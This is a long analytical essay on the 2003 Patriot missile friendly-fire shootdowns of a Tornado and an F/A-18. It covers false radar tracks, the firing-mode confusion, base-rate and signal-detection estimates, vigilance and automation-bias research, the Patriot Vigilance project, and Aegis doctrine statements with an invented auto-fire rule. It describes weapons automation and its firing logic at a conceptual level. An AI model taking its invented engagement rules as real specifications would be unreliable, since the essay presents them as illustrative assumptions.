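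Some evidence supports the false track. Central Command never explained how a computer could confuse an aircraft with something much faster, and interference would explain it. Postol told MIT Technology Review that two of the interceptors fired at friendly planes had made large course corrections to reach them, and that the planes' paths were far different from those of the supposed targets. If the battery had been tracking White's jet accurately, its missiles should not have needed to turn so far. Postol took the large corrections as a sign that the homing system was also faulty, since it should have searched only a small area.

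The agreement between batteries is harder to explain. A ghost's position depends on where the radar stands and when each pulse arrives, so two batteries should see ghosts in different places. For both to report one missile, the command post would have had to merge two false tracks or match one battery's ghost to something else. That could have happened. Pike thought separate reports from every radar had confused the computers, and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), which gave no cause for the shootdown, listed better "correlation" of airborne objects among its software fixes. Alpha's experience also fits misclassification better, because Riggs's sources described one symbol changing its label, with no new object appearing beside it.

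The false track is somewhat more likely, mainly because it accounts for the speed. Nobody can settle this from public evidence, and the Army may not have been able to either. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working that night, and soldiers had often complained to him that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board wrote that, for the friendly-fire incidents in general, there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

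The most useful check on a false track would have been a different kind of sensor, such as a satellite that could have detected a launch. The Army's 2003 paper lists failures to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over two of its networks. It also says that Patriot would probably be the only system to detect the short-range missiles Iraq was using. The tactical director should therefore have expected no warning from other systems, whether or not the missile was real.

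### One order with two meanings

In automatic mode, a launch required a track that the system judged to be a threat, no order to hold fire, and a ready launcher, all at the same time. Normally the launchers were ready before the track appeared. The standby rule reversed this sequence, so the track could already be present, and every other condition met, when a person made the launcher ready.

| Setting for ballistic missiles | What happens when a launcher comes to ready with a target waiting |
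|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The system can fire once an operator approves |
| Automatic | The system fires unless someone stops it |

The order to bring launchers to ready therefore meant "prepare" under one setting and "fire" under the other, and the wording didn't show which. Specialists in human error call this a mode error. Similarly, pressing a car's accelerator moves the car forward or backward depending on the gear. Drivers usually manage because they chose the gear themselves and can look down to check it. But the tactical director was in a different vehicle from the crew whose setting mattered, and had only seconds to give the order, with a missile apparently on its way.

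Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that implied. Ignorance is believable, because the Army's 2003 paper found that soldiers had "minimal" general knowledge of the values entered when setting up a Patriot and of how those values affected the air battle.

Better knowledge would have only partly fixed the safeguard. A commander who wants a second look needs a state in which the launchers are ready but the system waits for a decision. With the batteries in automatic mode, standby did not provide one, so the second look had to be finished before the order to get ready. But a careful officer readies the launchers first, while still deciding. Delaying the order until the director was certain would have left too little time to stop a real missile.

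The commanders could have created the missing step by switching to semi-automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but this would have added one more human action to a very short engagement. They could also have replaced "bring your launchers to ready" with a phrase that plainly meant permission to fire. That change would have had no drawback, but it would not have helped if the director had then concluded, as everyone else had, that the missile was real.

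### Who should have stopped the missiles

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general. According to Hawley, the board faulted the director for failing to abort the missiles after launch. It believed there was enough evidence at the time to do so.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Knowing that the target was an F/A-18 makes it easier to pick out the signs of an aircraft, which the director had to find among others that pointed to a missile.

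The board's evidence is not public, and it may have been stronger than Hawley allows. An officer who orders a battery to get ready and then sees missiles launch at least knows that something is wrong. Alpha's officers, who had been ordered to launch, doubted a similar track the same night, but they did so before firing and had more time. If White's father was right about the ten seconds, the director would have had less than that to notice the unintended launch, find evidence that the track was false and get the missiles destroyed. Aborting would also have left Echo Battery undefended against a missile that might carry chemical weapons. And if the track was false, its flight data might have given the director no reason to abort.

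The recorders were also broken, so the board probably had to establish what information the system held from other records and from what people remembered after everyone knew the result.

The Army's investigators saw causes beyond one officer. In his 2007 report, Hawley quotes the board of inquiry into the friendly-fire incidents as calling Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". That finding is hard to reconcile with a reprimand for an officer who had the same training and ran into a trap that the new safeguard had created.

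It's unclear whether the director ever received the reprimand. When Central Command released its summary, a spokeswoman said the military had determined that "no disciplinary action was warranted". General John Abizaid, who led the command, had asked for a review of the findings before their release. That review may have overturned the board's recommendation, but the spokeswoman did not know its outcome. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

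## What a veto must achieve when almost every aircraft is friendly

An operator's ability to prevent mistaken shots in 2003 also depended on how often the system was wrong when it proposed one. The Defense Science Board published figures that allow a rough estimate. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in a theater with about 60 Patriot fire units. Those units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile they engaged.

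### One in 20,500, or 18 percent

U.S. Patriot units wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, so the risk on a single flight was roughly 1 in 20,500. But they carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, so the chance that a given engagement was aimed at a friendly aircraft was 18 percent. The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to stop an engagement.

The Army's top air defender, Major General Stanley Green, preferred to count flights. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, he took the 15,800 sorties flown by mid-April and said that two shootdowns would mean "99.8 percent success". He was underselling his case, because the correct figure is 99.99 percent. But a high success rate per flight is compatible with a bad record per shot, because of the base rate, meaning how common each kind of object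 is before anyone looks at the evidence:

share of shots at friends = (friendly flights × error rate) ÷ (friendly flights × error rate + enemy missiles engaged)

With 41,000 flights and an error rate of 1 in 20,500, Patriot would engage two friendly aircraft by mistake. If it also engaged nine missiles, friendly aircraft would make up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same error rate would have made the share 2 of 902, or about 0.2 percent. Crews would then have been right to trust almost every shot the software proposed, even though it was no better at recognizing aircraft. To get the share below 1 percent with only nine missiles, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000 flights.

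The 18 percent is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for 2 out of 11 runs from about 2 to 52 percent, so the record is consistent with a system that aims one shot in 40 at friendly aircraft or one that aims half its shots at them. Other evidence makes pure bad luck less likely. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" in a military exercise in March 2000.

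The total combines two kinds of target with different error rates. One of the ten shots at supposed ballistic missiles was a mistake, whereas the only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One shot is a tiny sample, but Iraq reportedly fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems, so any other shot at a supposed one would also have been a mistake.

Sorties are also a crude denominator for the error rate. Several batteries might observe one flight, and each battery's computer reassessed its tracks every few seconds. The Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", so the error rate per observation was far below 1 in 20,500. But many flights may never have come near a battery, and the risk to those that did was higher than the average. Doubling the number of batteries could roughly double the opportunities for error even if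 the software stayed the same.

Counting shots avoids this problem but leaves out the mistakes that crews caught. Alpha Battery refused to fire on the second F/A-18, and including that case gives at least 3 false engagements out of 12. Adding the fifteen reported missiles that Echo Battery's crew ignored the next day would give 18 out of 27, though Riggs's sources only believed that those tracks were friendly aircraft. The system's calls to fire were therefore probably wrong more than 18 percent of the time.

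### What an imperfect operator saves and costs

Suppose, for simplicity, that the system proposes only the 11 engagements that took place, and that an operator stops half of those against friendly aircraft and 5 percent of those against missiles. Both rates are assumptions for illustration. On average, this operator saves one aircraft and lets 0.45 missiles through. About one in ten of the remaining shots is still aimed at a friendly aircraft.

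Whether that is a good trade depends on how many missiles are coming and how much harm each would do. The two shootdowns killed three people, or 1.5 per aircraft. If every missile that the operator wrongly spares reaches its target, then:

net lives saved = 1.5 − (0.05 × incoming missiles × deaths per missile)

| Incoming missiles | 1 death per missile | 10 deaths per missile | 100 deaths per missile |
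|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −8.5 |
| 9 | +1.1 | −3.0 | −43.5 |
| 50 | −1.0 | −23.5 | −248.5 |

With nine missiles, the operator's veto breaks even at about 3.3 deaths per missile, and above that it causes more deaths than it prevents. The table assumes two false engagements throughout, because that number depends mainly on friendly flights.

Stars and Stripes reported that one Iraqi cruise missile that got past the defenses injured two people in Kuwait City and that another left a crater outside a Marine headquarters camp. At that level of harm, a veto as good as this one would have been worth having. But the coalition was worried about chemical warheads, and a crew looking at a missile symbol couldn't tell which column of the table applied.

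The calculation probably overstates the harm of wrongly vetoing a shot at a missile, since the missile may land in empty desert or be intercepted by another battery. It also leaves out the wider damage of shooting down friendly aircraft, such as pilots coming to treat Patriot radars as a threat.

The Board thought that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq. The table supports both judgments. The case for a veto was even stronger for anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none at the batteries, an operator who refused every engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile would have let no real one through.

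### Telling friend from foe, and deciding how sure to be

An operator cannot choose the 50 percent and the 5 percent separately, because an operator who stops more false engagements by becoming more suspicious will also stop more real ones. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off by separating how well a person can distinguish two states of the world from how cautiously the person sets the threshold for responding (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check a machine's output.

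In the simplest version, the operator boils the evidence down to a single score for how friendly a target looks. Friendly aircraft score higher than missiles on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures the ability to tell them apart. The threshold is the score above which the operator vetoes the shot. If z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, then:

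d′ = z(share of false engagements stopped) − z(share of real engagements stopped)

For the assumed operator, this is 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. Keeping that ability fixed and moving only the threshold gives:

| Threshold for a veto | False engagements stopped | Real engagements stopped | Aircraft saved, of 2 | Missiles let through, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Middle | 50% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.45 |
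| Low | 80% | 21% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Only a larger d′ improves both results at once. If d′ falls to 1, an operator who still stops half of the false engagements will also stop 16 percent of the real ones. If d′ is zero, the operator is guessing and must stop half of the real ones too. If the target of the crew that fired on White's F/A-18 was a false track, their d′ may have been close to zero, and more caution would not then have helped them tell it from a real missile.

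Time pressure mainly damages the ability to tell targets apart. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their own. They were worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones when they had less time. The system's answers helped, but final accuracy was only 78 to 80 percent because participants overruled many correct answers and missed many of the rare errors. They would have done much better by accepting every answer. Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors per time limit, too few for a good test.

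These participants were untrained, and they were judging faces rather than radar tracks. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* describes an older experiment that is closer to an operator approving a machine's proposal. Thirty pilots flew eight descent scenarios, each containing a conflict between the instructions they received, or between an instruction and what the automated system did with it. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the machine's action. They performed worst when the system did more than they expected, which is roughly what happened to the tactical director who ordered the launchers to ready.

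Time pressure can also move the threshold. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* reports that people given two or four seconds became biased toward answering that two faces matched. But training, expectations and orders are more obvious influences, and an army has some control over those.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, though their ability to detect targets hardly changed. In such experiments, the share of missed targets can rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

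An operator with a veto is looking for a rare target, the false engagement. Crews who had practiced on simulated battles in which the computer was nearly always right would have learned to expect almost none. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, as a crew might in a drill. In the same research, a short burst of trials with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets afterward. Drills full of false tracks might therefore make crews more willing to veto, if trainers could reproduce such tracks.

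Similarly, participants in the simulated gunfights of *Friendly fire and the sustained attention to response task* shot more friends when most of the people they met were foes, and faster shooters made more of these mistakes. The two experiments had only seven and thirteen participants, but the link between speed and mistakes is relevant to the Army's emphasis on firing early. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2008) argued that training should deliberately counter the expectations that bias such decisions.

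The machine's advice may also shift the threshold. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a recommended answer changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient. Such recommendations are not always harmful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who freely accept a machine's advice. When the machine is more accurate than they are, they can outperform a scheme that sends disagreements to a second person, even if they are poor at spotting bad advice. The result reverses when the people are more accurate.

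People with military training can still question an AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for young, university-educated members of the public. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested.

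That is encouraging, but the cadets had an easier job than a Patriot crew. In the rounds compared, they could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft, such as the shape of its tail, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such features to check. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so the cadets had good reason to doubt it.

The best threshold depends on the same quantities as the table of lives saved. An operator who wants to minimize deaths should veto when the evidence favors a friendly aircraft by more than:

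(real engagements ÷ false engagements) × (deaths per missile ÷ deaths per aircraft)

With nine real engagements, two false ones and ten deaths per missile, the evidence would have to be 30 times (4.5 × 6.7) more likely to come from a friendly aircraft than from a missile. At one death per missile, a factor of three would be enough. A crew that fears a chemical attack may therefore be right to demand strong evidence before holding fire, even if it knows that the system is often wrong.

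### How many seconds remain

The crew also needs time to collect that evidence. A fuller version of the 1987 manual's countdown subtracts the delays before the crew has the information it needs:

decision time = (range ÷ closing speed) − interceptor flight time − display and communication delays

Range here means the distance the target covers from when it becomes visible to the radar to the last point where the interceptor can safely meet it. The figures below are assumptions, not Patriot specifications, and each target is assumed to fly at a constant speed.

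| | Target at aircraft speed | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 50 km | 75 km |
| Closing speed | 250 m/s | 1,500 m/s |
| Time to cover the range | 200 s | 50 s |
| Interceptor flight time | 15 s | 15 s |
| Display delay | 5 s | 5 s |
| One question and answer by radio | 15 s | 15 s |
| Decision time | 165 s | 15 s |

The radio call uses a twelfth of the 180 seconds the crew would otherwise have for the aircraft, and half of the 30 seconds they would have for the missile. Late detection also takes a much larger share of the decision time for the missile. If the radar detects each target only after it has covered a fifth of the range, decision time falls from 165 to 125 seconds for the aircraft and from 15 to 5 for the missile. Rockets and mortar shells can leave even less time.

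The missile figure is at least realistic. *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, an Air Force article by Kelly White, quotes a Patriot officer as saying that operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. The officer added that a shared air picture, sent over the data link, was vital to having enough time and information.

An aircraft that the computer mislabels as a missile still flies at the speed of an aircraft, so the Patriot crew may have more time than the label suggests. That may have been true of the Tornado, although the sources disagree about how long the crew had. When the track is false, the countdown depends on the apparent speed of a missile that doesn't exist, so the crew has only as much time as a real missile would allow.

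Extra seconds help only if they bring new evidence. In the simple model, d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent looks, so four looks would double it. But repeated looks through the same radar and software can contain the same error. Waiting would probably have helped with the Tornado, whose flight path was about to change. If interference created the missile track near Karbala, watching it longer might only have made the crew more confident that the missile was real.

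## Whether long quiet periods caused the errors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, sent an email asking how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who received the email through his director, said the general was referring to Patriot crews having shot down a couple of aircraft they shouldn't have.

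Vane's question implies that the human veto failed because people who watch a screen where almost nothing happens are in no state to judge the one event that matters. If so, the Army should have looked for ways to keep crews alert, but if this theory is wrong, even a fully alert crew could have made the same mistakes.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane's request started a study called the Patriot Vigilance project. He wanted to know how the air defense branch had got into a position where incidents like the shootdowns were almost inevitable. The boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the shootdowns, and he did not want that repeated. According to Hawley's 2007 account, the staff spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the boards, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. They briefed Vane that October. Hawley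 doesn't mention interviews with the two crews, and the project ran no experiments.

The resulting causal model begins decades before the war, with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army then neither fully fixed the classification errors that its tests revealed nor warned crews about them. Apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of trusting the system. Training consisted of what the boards called "rote drills", and the Army's assignment practices put inexperienced people in key positions. The model ends with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

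This causal chain does not include boredom, despite the project's name. It includes lapses of vigilance only as a result of automation bias, because people who trust a system too much stop watching it closely. Besides inattention, Vane had complained that operators failed to take in what their displays showed and that they had an "absolute trust in automation".

### Four explanations

At least four explanations are mixed together in the general's question and the project's answer:

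| Explanation | What happens to the crew | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | They get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on | Missed alarms and late responses, especially after a long time on watch |
| Automation bias | They accept the machine's output without adequate checking | False alarms accepted despite contrary evidence within reach, and threats missed when the machine doesn't flag them |
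| Loss of situation awareness | Having only watched an automated process, they no longer know what is around them, what it means and what it will do next | A prompt reaction to the alarm, followed by a scramble for context and confusion about what the system is doing |
| Obedience to training | They do what drills and orders have taught them, whatever they privately believe | Similar behavior from crews with the same training, and different behavior once the instructions change |

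These causes can occur together, and training can itself produce automation bias. But they call for different remedies. Shorter watches would help with a vigilance decrement but not with errors made by a crew that was following its training.

### What a long watch does to a person

Research on vigilance grew out of a wartime problem with radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like device whose hand moved in steps and reported occasional double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that detection reliably declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the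 decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, so an order to stay alert would have been a poor answer to Vane.

In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described in the same review, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. Between 2 and 36 percent of the rows contained a larger disk, depending on the condition. Over time, people tended to report fewer of the real targets, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to distinguish targets from other rows, measured by d′, did not change, but they had become more reluctant to report a target.

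Researchers still disagree about whether long watches also reduce the ability to tell signals from noise. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a substantial average decline. Critics replied that many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms to begin with. When people grow more reluctant to report a signal, their detections fall but their false alarms barely can, so the reluctance looks like lost ability. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can distort the results, but think it goes too far to dismiss every reported loss of ability.

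The Patriot crews made the opposite error. They took a missile symbol for a real missile and launched or readied their own missiles within about a minute. Nothing in the public record suggests that either crew missed an alarm or was slow to notice one. In the experiments, after a long time on watch, people usually become less likely to report things that aren't there.

The computer's job was to detect missiles, and the operators had to catch its mistakes. A defender of the vigilance explanation could therefore answer that an inattentive operator would miss a rare mistake and let the launch go ahead. But each of Patriot's mistakes came with a symbol that appeared to show a missile heading for the crew or for troops nearby. If a telephone call was enough to restore the performance of Mackworth's participants, such a symbol should have been enough to restore the crew's attention. A crew might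 still be slow to suspect an error because errors are rare, but that depends on how often the system is wrong, not on how long the crew has been on watch.

The watches were probably not quiet, either. Missile engagements were rare, with nine in 30 days among about 60 fire units, or roughly one for every 200 days that a unit spent in the war. But the coalition was flying nearly 1,400 sorties a day, so crews had plenty of traffic to follow. The crew that fired on the Tornado had already shot down a ballistic missile, and had heard about the grenade attack at a nearby base a little over an hour earlier. The battalion that shot down White's F/A-18 had been seeing false missiles for weeks and expected real ones with chemical warheads. Vane's description of 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom seems to fit peacetime duty better than either of these nights.

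The only reported case in which nobody was watching the screen occurred between the two shootdowns, when a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, published by Government Executive in July 2003, reports that the battery was running automatically because its crew had left to take cover.

Fatigue is harder to rule out. Both shootdowns took place at night, and the main public accounts don't include how long either crew had been awake or on shift. Sleep loss speeds up the vigilance decrement, and fatigue also comes up in the USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy jet in 2024. Fatigue may have impaired the Patriot crews' judgment after the alarm, but it can do that after a busy night as well as a quiet one.

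### Whether the crews trusted the screen too much

Automation bias, the project's own diagnosis, predicts the kind of error that occurred, because people who rely too much on a machine accept its false alarms. It is less certain how strong this bias is among trained people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

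In the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, which supports the same conclusion. The experiment could not test whether people overlook a threat because the machine gives no warning, since participants never had a chance to act without advice.

The cadets were sensible to follow an adviser more readily when it was described as well tested, provided the description was true. Patriot's users did not know what the Army's own tests had found. A crew that trusted the screen because it did not know these results was drawing a reasonable conclusion from bad information, so the fault lay in the information rather than in a bias of the crew.

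More recent work suggests that a single success may undo the warning effect of a failure, even without a long quiet period. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, an error with no outward sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when such a task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct their confidence. The numbers are small, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

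There are rough parallels in 2003. The crew that fired on the Tornado had succeeded against a real missile in its previous engagement. The day after shooting down White, Echo Battery's crew refused to believe that any of fifteen reported missiles were real. Killing a pilot from one's own side is a far greater shock than watching software fail, so Echo's distrust unsurprisingly lasted into the next day.

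Automation bias partly fits the Tornado case. A crew that trusted the computer less might have waited when no other unit reported a missile. But the lieutenant did try to check, and the answers she got contained so little information that it's hard to say she ignored them.

The diagnosis fits the F/A-18 case less well. White's battalion already knew its screens showed false missiles, and Echo's crew had specific reasons to think this one was real. Nobody had time to examine the flight data, which might have looked convincing anyway. An alert, skeptical and well-trained crew could have made the same decision. Automation bias better describes the Army's attitude to Patriot before the war than this crew's response to the evidence on its screen.

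### Whether quiet watches wore away the knowledge needed to doubt

Operators with little to do may stop following the aircraft around them, which would support Vane's theory better than the claim that bored operators miss signals. Hawley interprets the "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to get back into the control process and work out what was happening. Operators in that position would see an alarm at once but would not know what else it could be. Quiet watches would then lead operators to believe false alarms, which is the error the crews made in 2003.

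*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes this loss of familiarity on two time scales. In the short term, a person who has been monitoring an automatic process is slower to notice a problem and to take the right action. Over a longer period, operators lose skills they no longer practice. The report recommends simulator sessions, but warns that faults nobody has yet experienced are difficult to simulate.

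A 2003 Army lessons-learned briefing, obtained by Government Executive and written before the project began, provides independent evidence of the slower kind of loss. According to the briefing, the Army had trained Patriot's tactical control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". This supports the idea that crews lacked the knowledge to doubt an alarm. But the briefing attributes the loss to what the Army chose to teach, so an officer who was busy practicing missile engagements every shift would have lost the same skills.

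Better awareness of the traffic might have helped with the Tornado. An operator who had followed its track before the label changed could have remembered it flying like an aircraft, though it isn't publicly known whether the battery had tracked it for long enough. A simpler reason for the crew's ignorance was that their communications equipment had not arrived. Even an attentive operator can't follow a return flight that is missing from the display and nobody has mentioned over the radio.

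The order that led to White's death is a clearer example of lost situation awareness, because the tactical director had lost track of what the system would do next. Boredom is an unlikely reason, since the standby arrangement was at most ten days old and the director had only seconds to think.

Alpha Battery is the best available comparison, because its crew belonged to the same battalion and was on duty the same night. Alpha's officers held their fire, so years of narrow training and quiet watches had eroded but not destroyed their ability to question a track. Having more time seems to have mattered more than having had a busier watch.

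### Whether the crews did what the Army had taught them

In Hawley's judgment, both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. This differs from automation bias, in which a crew fires because it believes the machine, although an observer could easily confuse the two. A crew following its training may doubt the machine and fire anyway, because it has practiced engaging early in every drill. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. If standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up in the organization, and an experiment on individual judgment will not detect them.

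Telling the two apart in 2003 would require knowing what the crews believed when they fired. Their statements to the boards might show this, but the reports that the project used are classified. For the Tornado, obedience explains a good deal without any assumption about the crew's state of mind, since the rules allowed the shot and the training favored speed.

It explains less about White's death. Alpha's officers had the same training as Echo's but did not obey an order to launch, and the tactical director had not meant to give one.

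The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado most likely acted as the Army had trained it to, with too little information to see why it shouldn't. The F/A-18 shootdown most likely resulted from a convincing false picture combined with confusion about the firing mode. Long quiet periods may have contributed to both by letting skills fade, but the evidence for that is indirect, and other explanations better account for most of what the crews did.

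### How much the 1992 warning proves

The strongest support for the project's diagnosis seems to be that Hawley had already made it in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

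This is difficult to check against the text, because the paper was not published until 2005, as *The Human Side of Automation*, and it cites research from as late as 2004. The passages closest to the Patriot diagnosis, on automation bias and on the false sense of security that comes from believing a system is always right, both cite a 1996 work. Hawley may have made the same points in 1992 from other sources, but we can't tell from the published version.

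The nearest public text from the time is Hawley (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, a report on contract work he did for the Army in 1992 and 1993. Hawley named loss of situation awareness and decay of skills as the two main dangers. He expected operators to be slow to detect an abnormal situation and to take too long to decide what to do. On a generous reading, this includes crews who failed to spot the computer's mistake in time. But it suggests hesitation, and the crews of 2003 acted fast on a threat that wasn't there.

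Two less prominent passages in the report come closer to describing the 2003 errors. Hawley doubted that Patriot's semi-automatic mode gave people real control. He saw little difference between making routine log entries and mechanically pressing switches in response to a machine's decisions, and thought the practice left commanders with the impression that operators had a meaningful role. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot by hand, as it probably did, Hawley had described the weakness well nine years earlier. The report also cites a warning that operators easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. The warning concerned proposed systems with adjustable levels of automation, but it closely matches the tactical director's error.

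The warning included no date or error rate. Hawley acknowledges this limit, writing that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often. The range of errors is also wide, since Hawley and colleagues discuss both operators who trust automation too much and operators who lose trust after repeated failures. The same paper could therefore have explained a crew ignoring a real missile in 2003. There had also been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, so it took no special theory to expect another.

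Still, the Army's own prediction, that crews could safely rely on the automatic mode, was wrong. After the Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley deserves credit for warning against that course, but his warning does little to show which of the four explanations accounts for the errors.

It also gave him a stake in the answer. Before the project began, he told his director that the shootdowns did not surprise him, and he has written that they had been waiting to happen ever since the Army adopted the automatic mode. An investigator who starts from that view may find it confirmed in almost any inquiry documents. Readers can't easily correct for this, because the 2007 report takes some of its most telling phrases, such as "blind faith in technology", from classified reports and quotes them without their context. The Defense Science Board came to similar conclusions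 about training and trust, which is some reassurance, though both groups studied the same few events.

The crews that correctly fired at the nine real missiles worked under the same training system and in the same culture of trust that the causal model describes. The model can therefore help explain why nobody caught the two errors, but not why those engagements went wrong and the others didn't. To find that out, researchers would have to put many crews through the same engagements while varying the length of the watch, the training and the reliability of the software. In 1993 Hawley was building a simulator for research on how operators perform under different degrees of automation, but the contract ended for lack of funds before he could finish it.

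## Aegis: firing rules set in advance by the captain

The U.S. Navy's Aegis is a defensive system much like Patriot, but the Navy runs it with different people, rules and habits, so it provides some of the comparison that the Patriot cases lack. Aegis links a warship's radar to its missiles and guns. The Navy first fielded it in 1983 and had it on more than 80 ships by 2018. Its central computer, called Command and Decision, can track aircraft and missiles, label them and fire at them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, matches the automatic functions of the two systems almost one for one.

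Aegis differs from Patriot mainly in who sets the firing rules. Patriot crews in 2003 could adjust some values, but engineers had written the logic years earlier. On an Aegis ship, the captain approves "doctrine statements", which are stored if-then rules for which tracks the computer may label, propose to engage, or engage by itself.

### What the statements control

Some statements only sort tracks. According to CSET, one kind sends an IFF query to everything in a chosen area. Another assigns an identity based on a track's position, speed, course and IFF reply. A third removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter, so a badly written one could hide a real object from the crew.

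Statements about weapons use one of three settings, and the crew can also work entirely by hand. *Army of None* describes them as follows:

| Setting | What the computer does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Prepare the shot and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Complete it and fire |
| Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main air defense weapon) | Prepares more of the shot | Take a deliberate action to fire |
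| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions | Nothing, unless they want to stop it |

The captain can mix these settings, for example by requiring approval to fire at aircraft while letting the computer fire at cruise missiles by itself.

Work on the statements begins months before a deployment. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission and the intelligence, then proposes statements to the captain. The board groups them into packages, some for when the crew can examine each threat and others for attacks too large for that. Only the captain may activate them, unless the captain has delegated this authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat on the captain's behalf.

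### One statement and three tracks

An invented statement, in plain words, could read, "If a track is within 12 nautical miles, below 1,000 feet, faster than 450 knots and heading for the ship, and has not answered IFF as a friend, engage it under Auto-Special." The table applies this statement to three imaginary tracks.

| Condition | Cruise missile | Climbing airliner | Navy jet flying home low, transponder broken |
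|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 miles | 12 miles | 10 miles | 11 miles |
| Below 1,000 feet | 50 feet | 12,950 feet (fails) | 800 feet |
| Faster than 450 knots | 550 knots | 385 knots (fails) | 480 knots |
| Heading for the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly IFF reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Computer fires | Computer does not fire | Computer fires |

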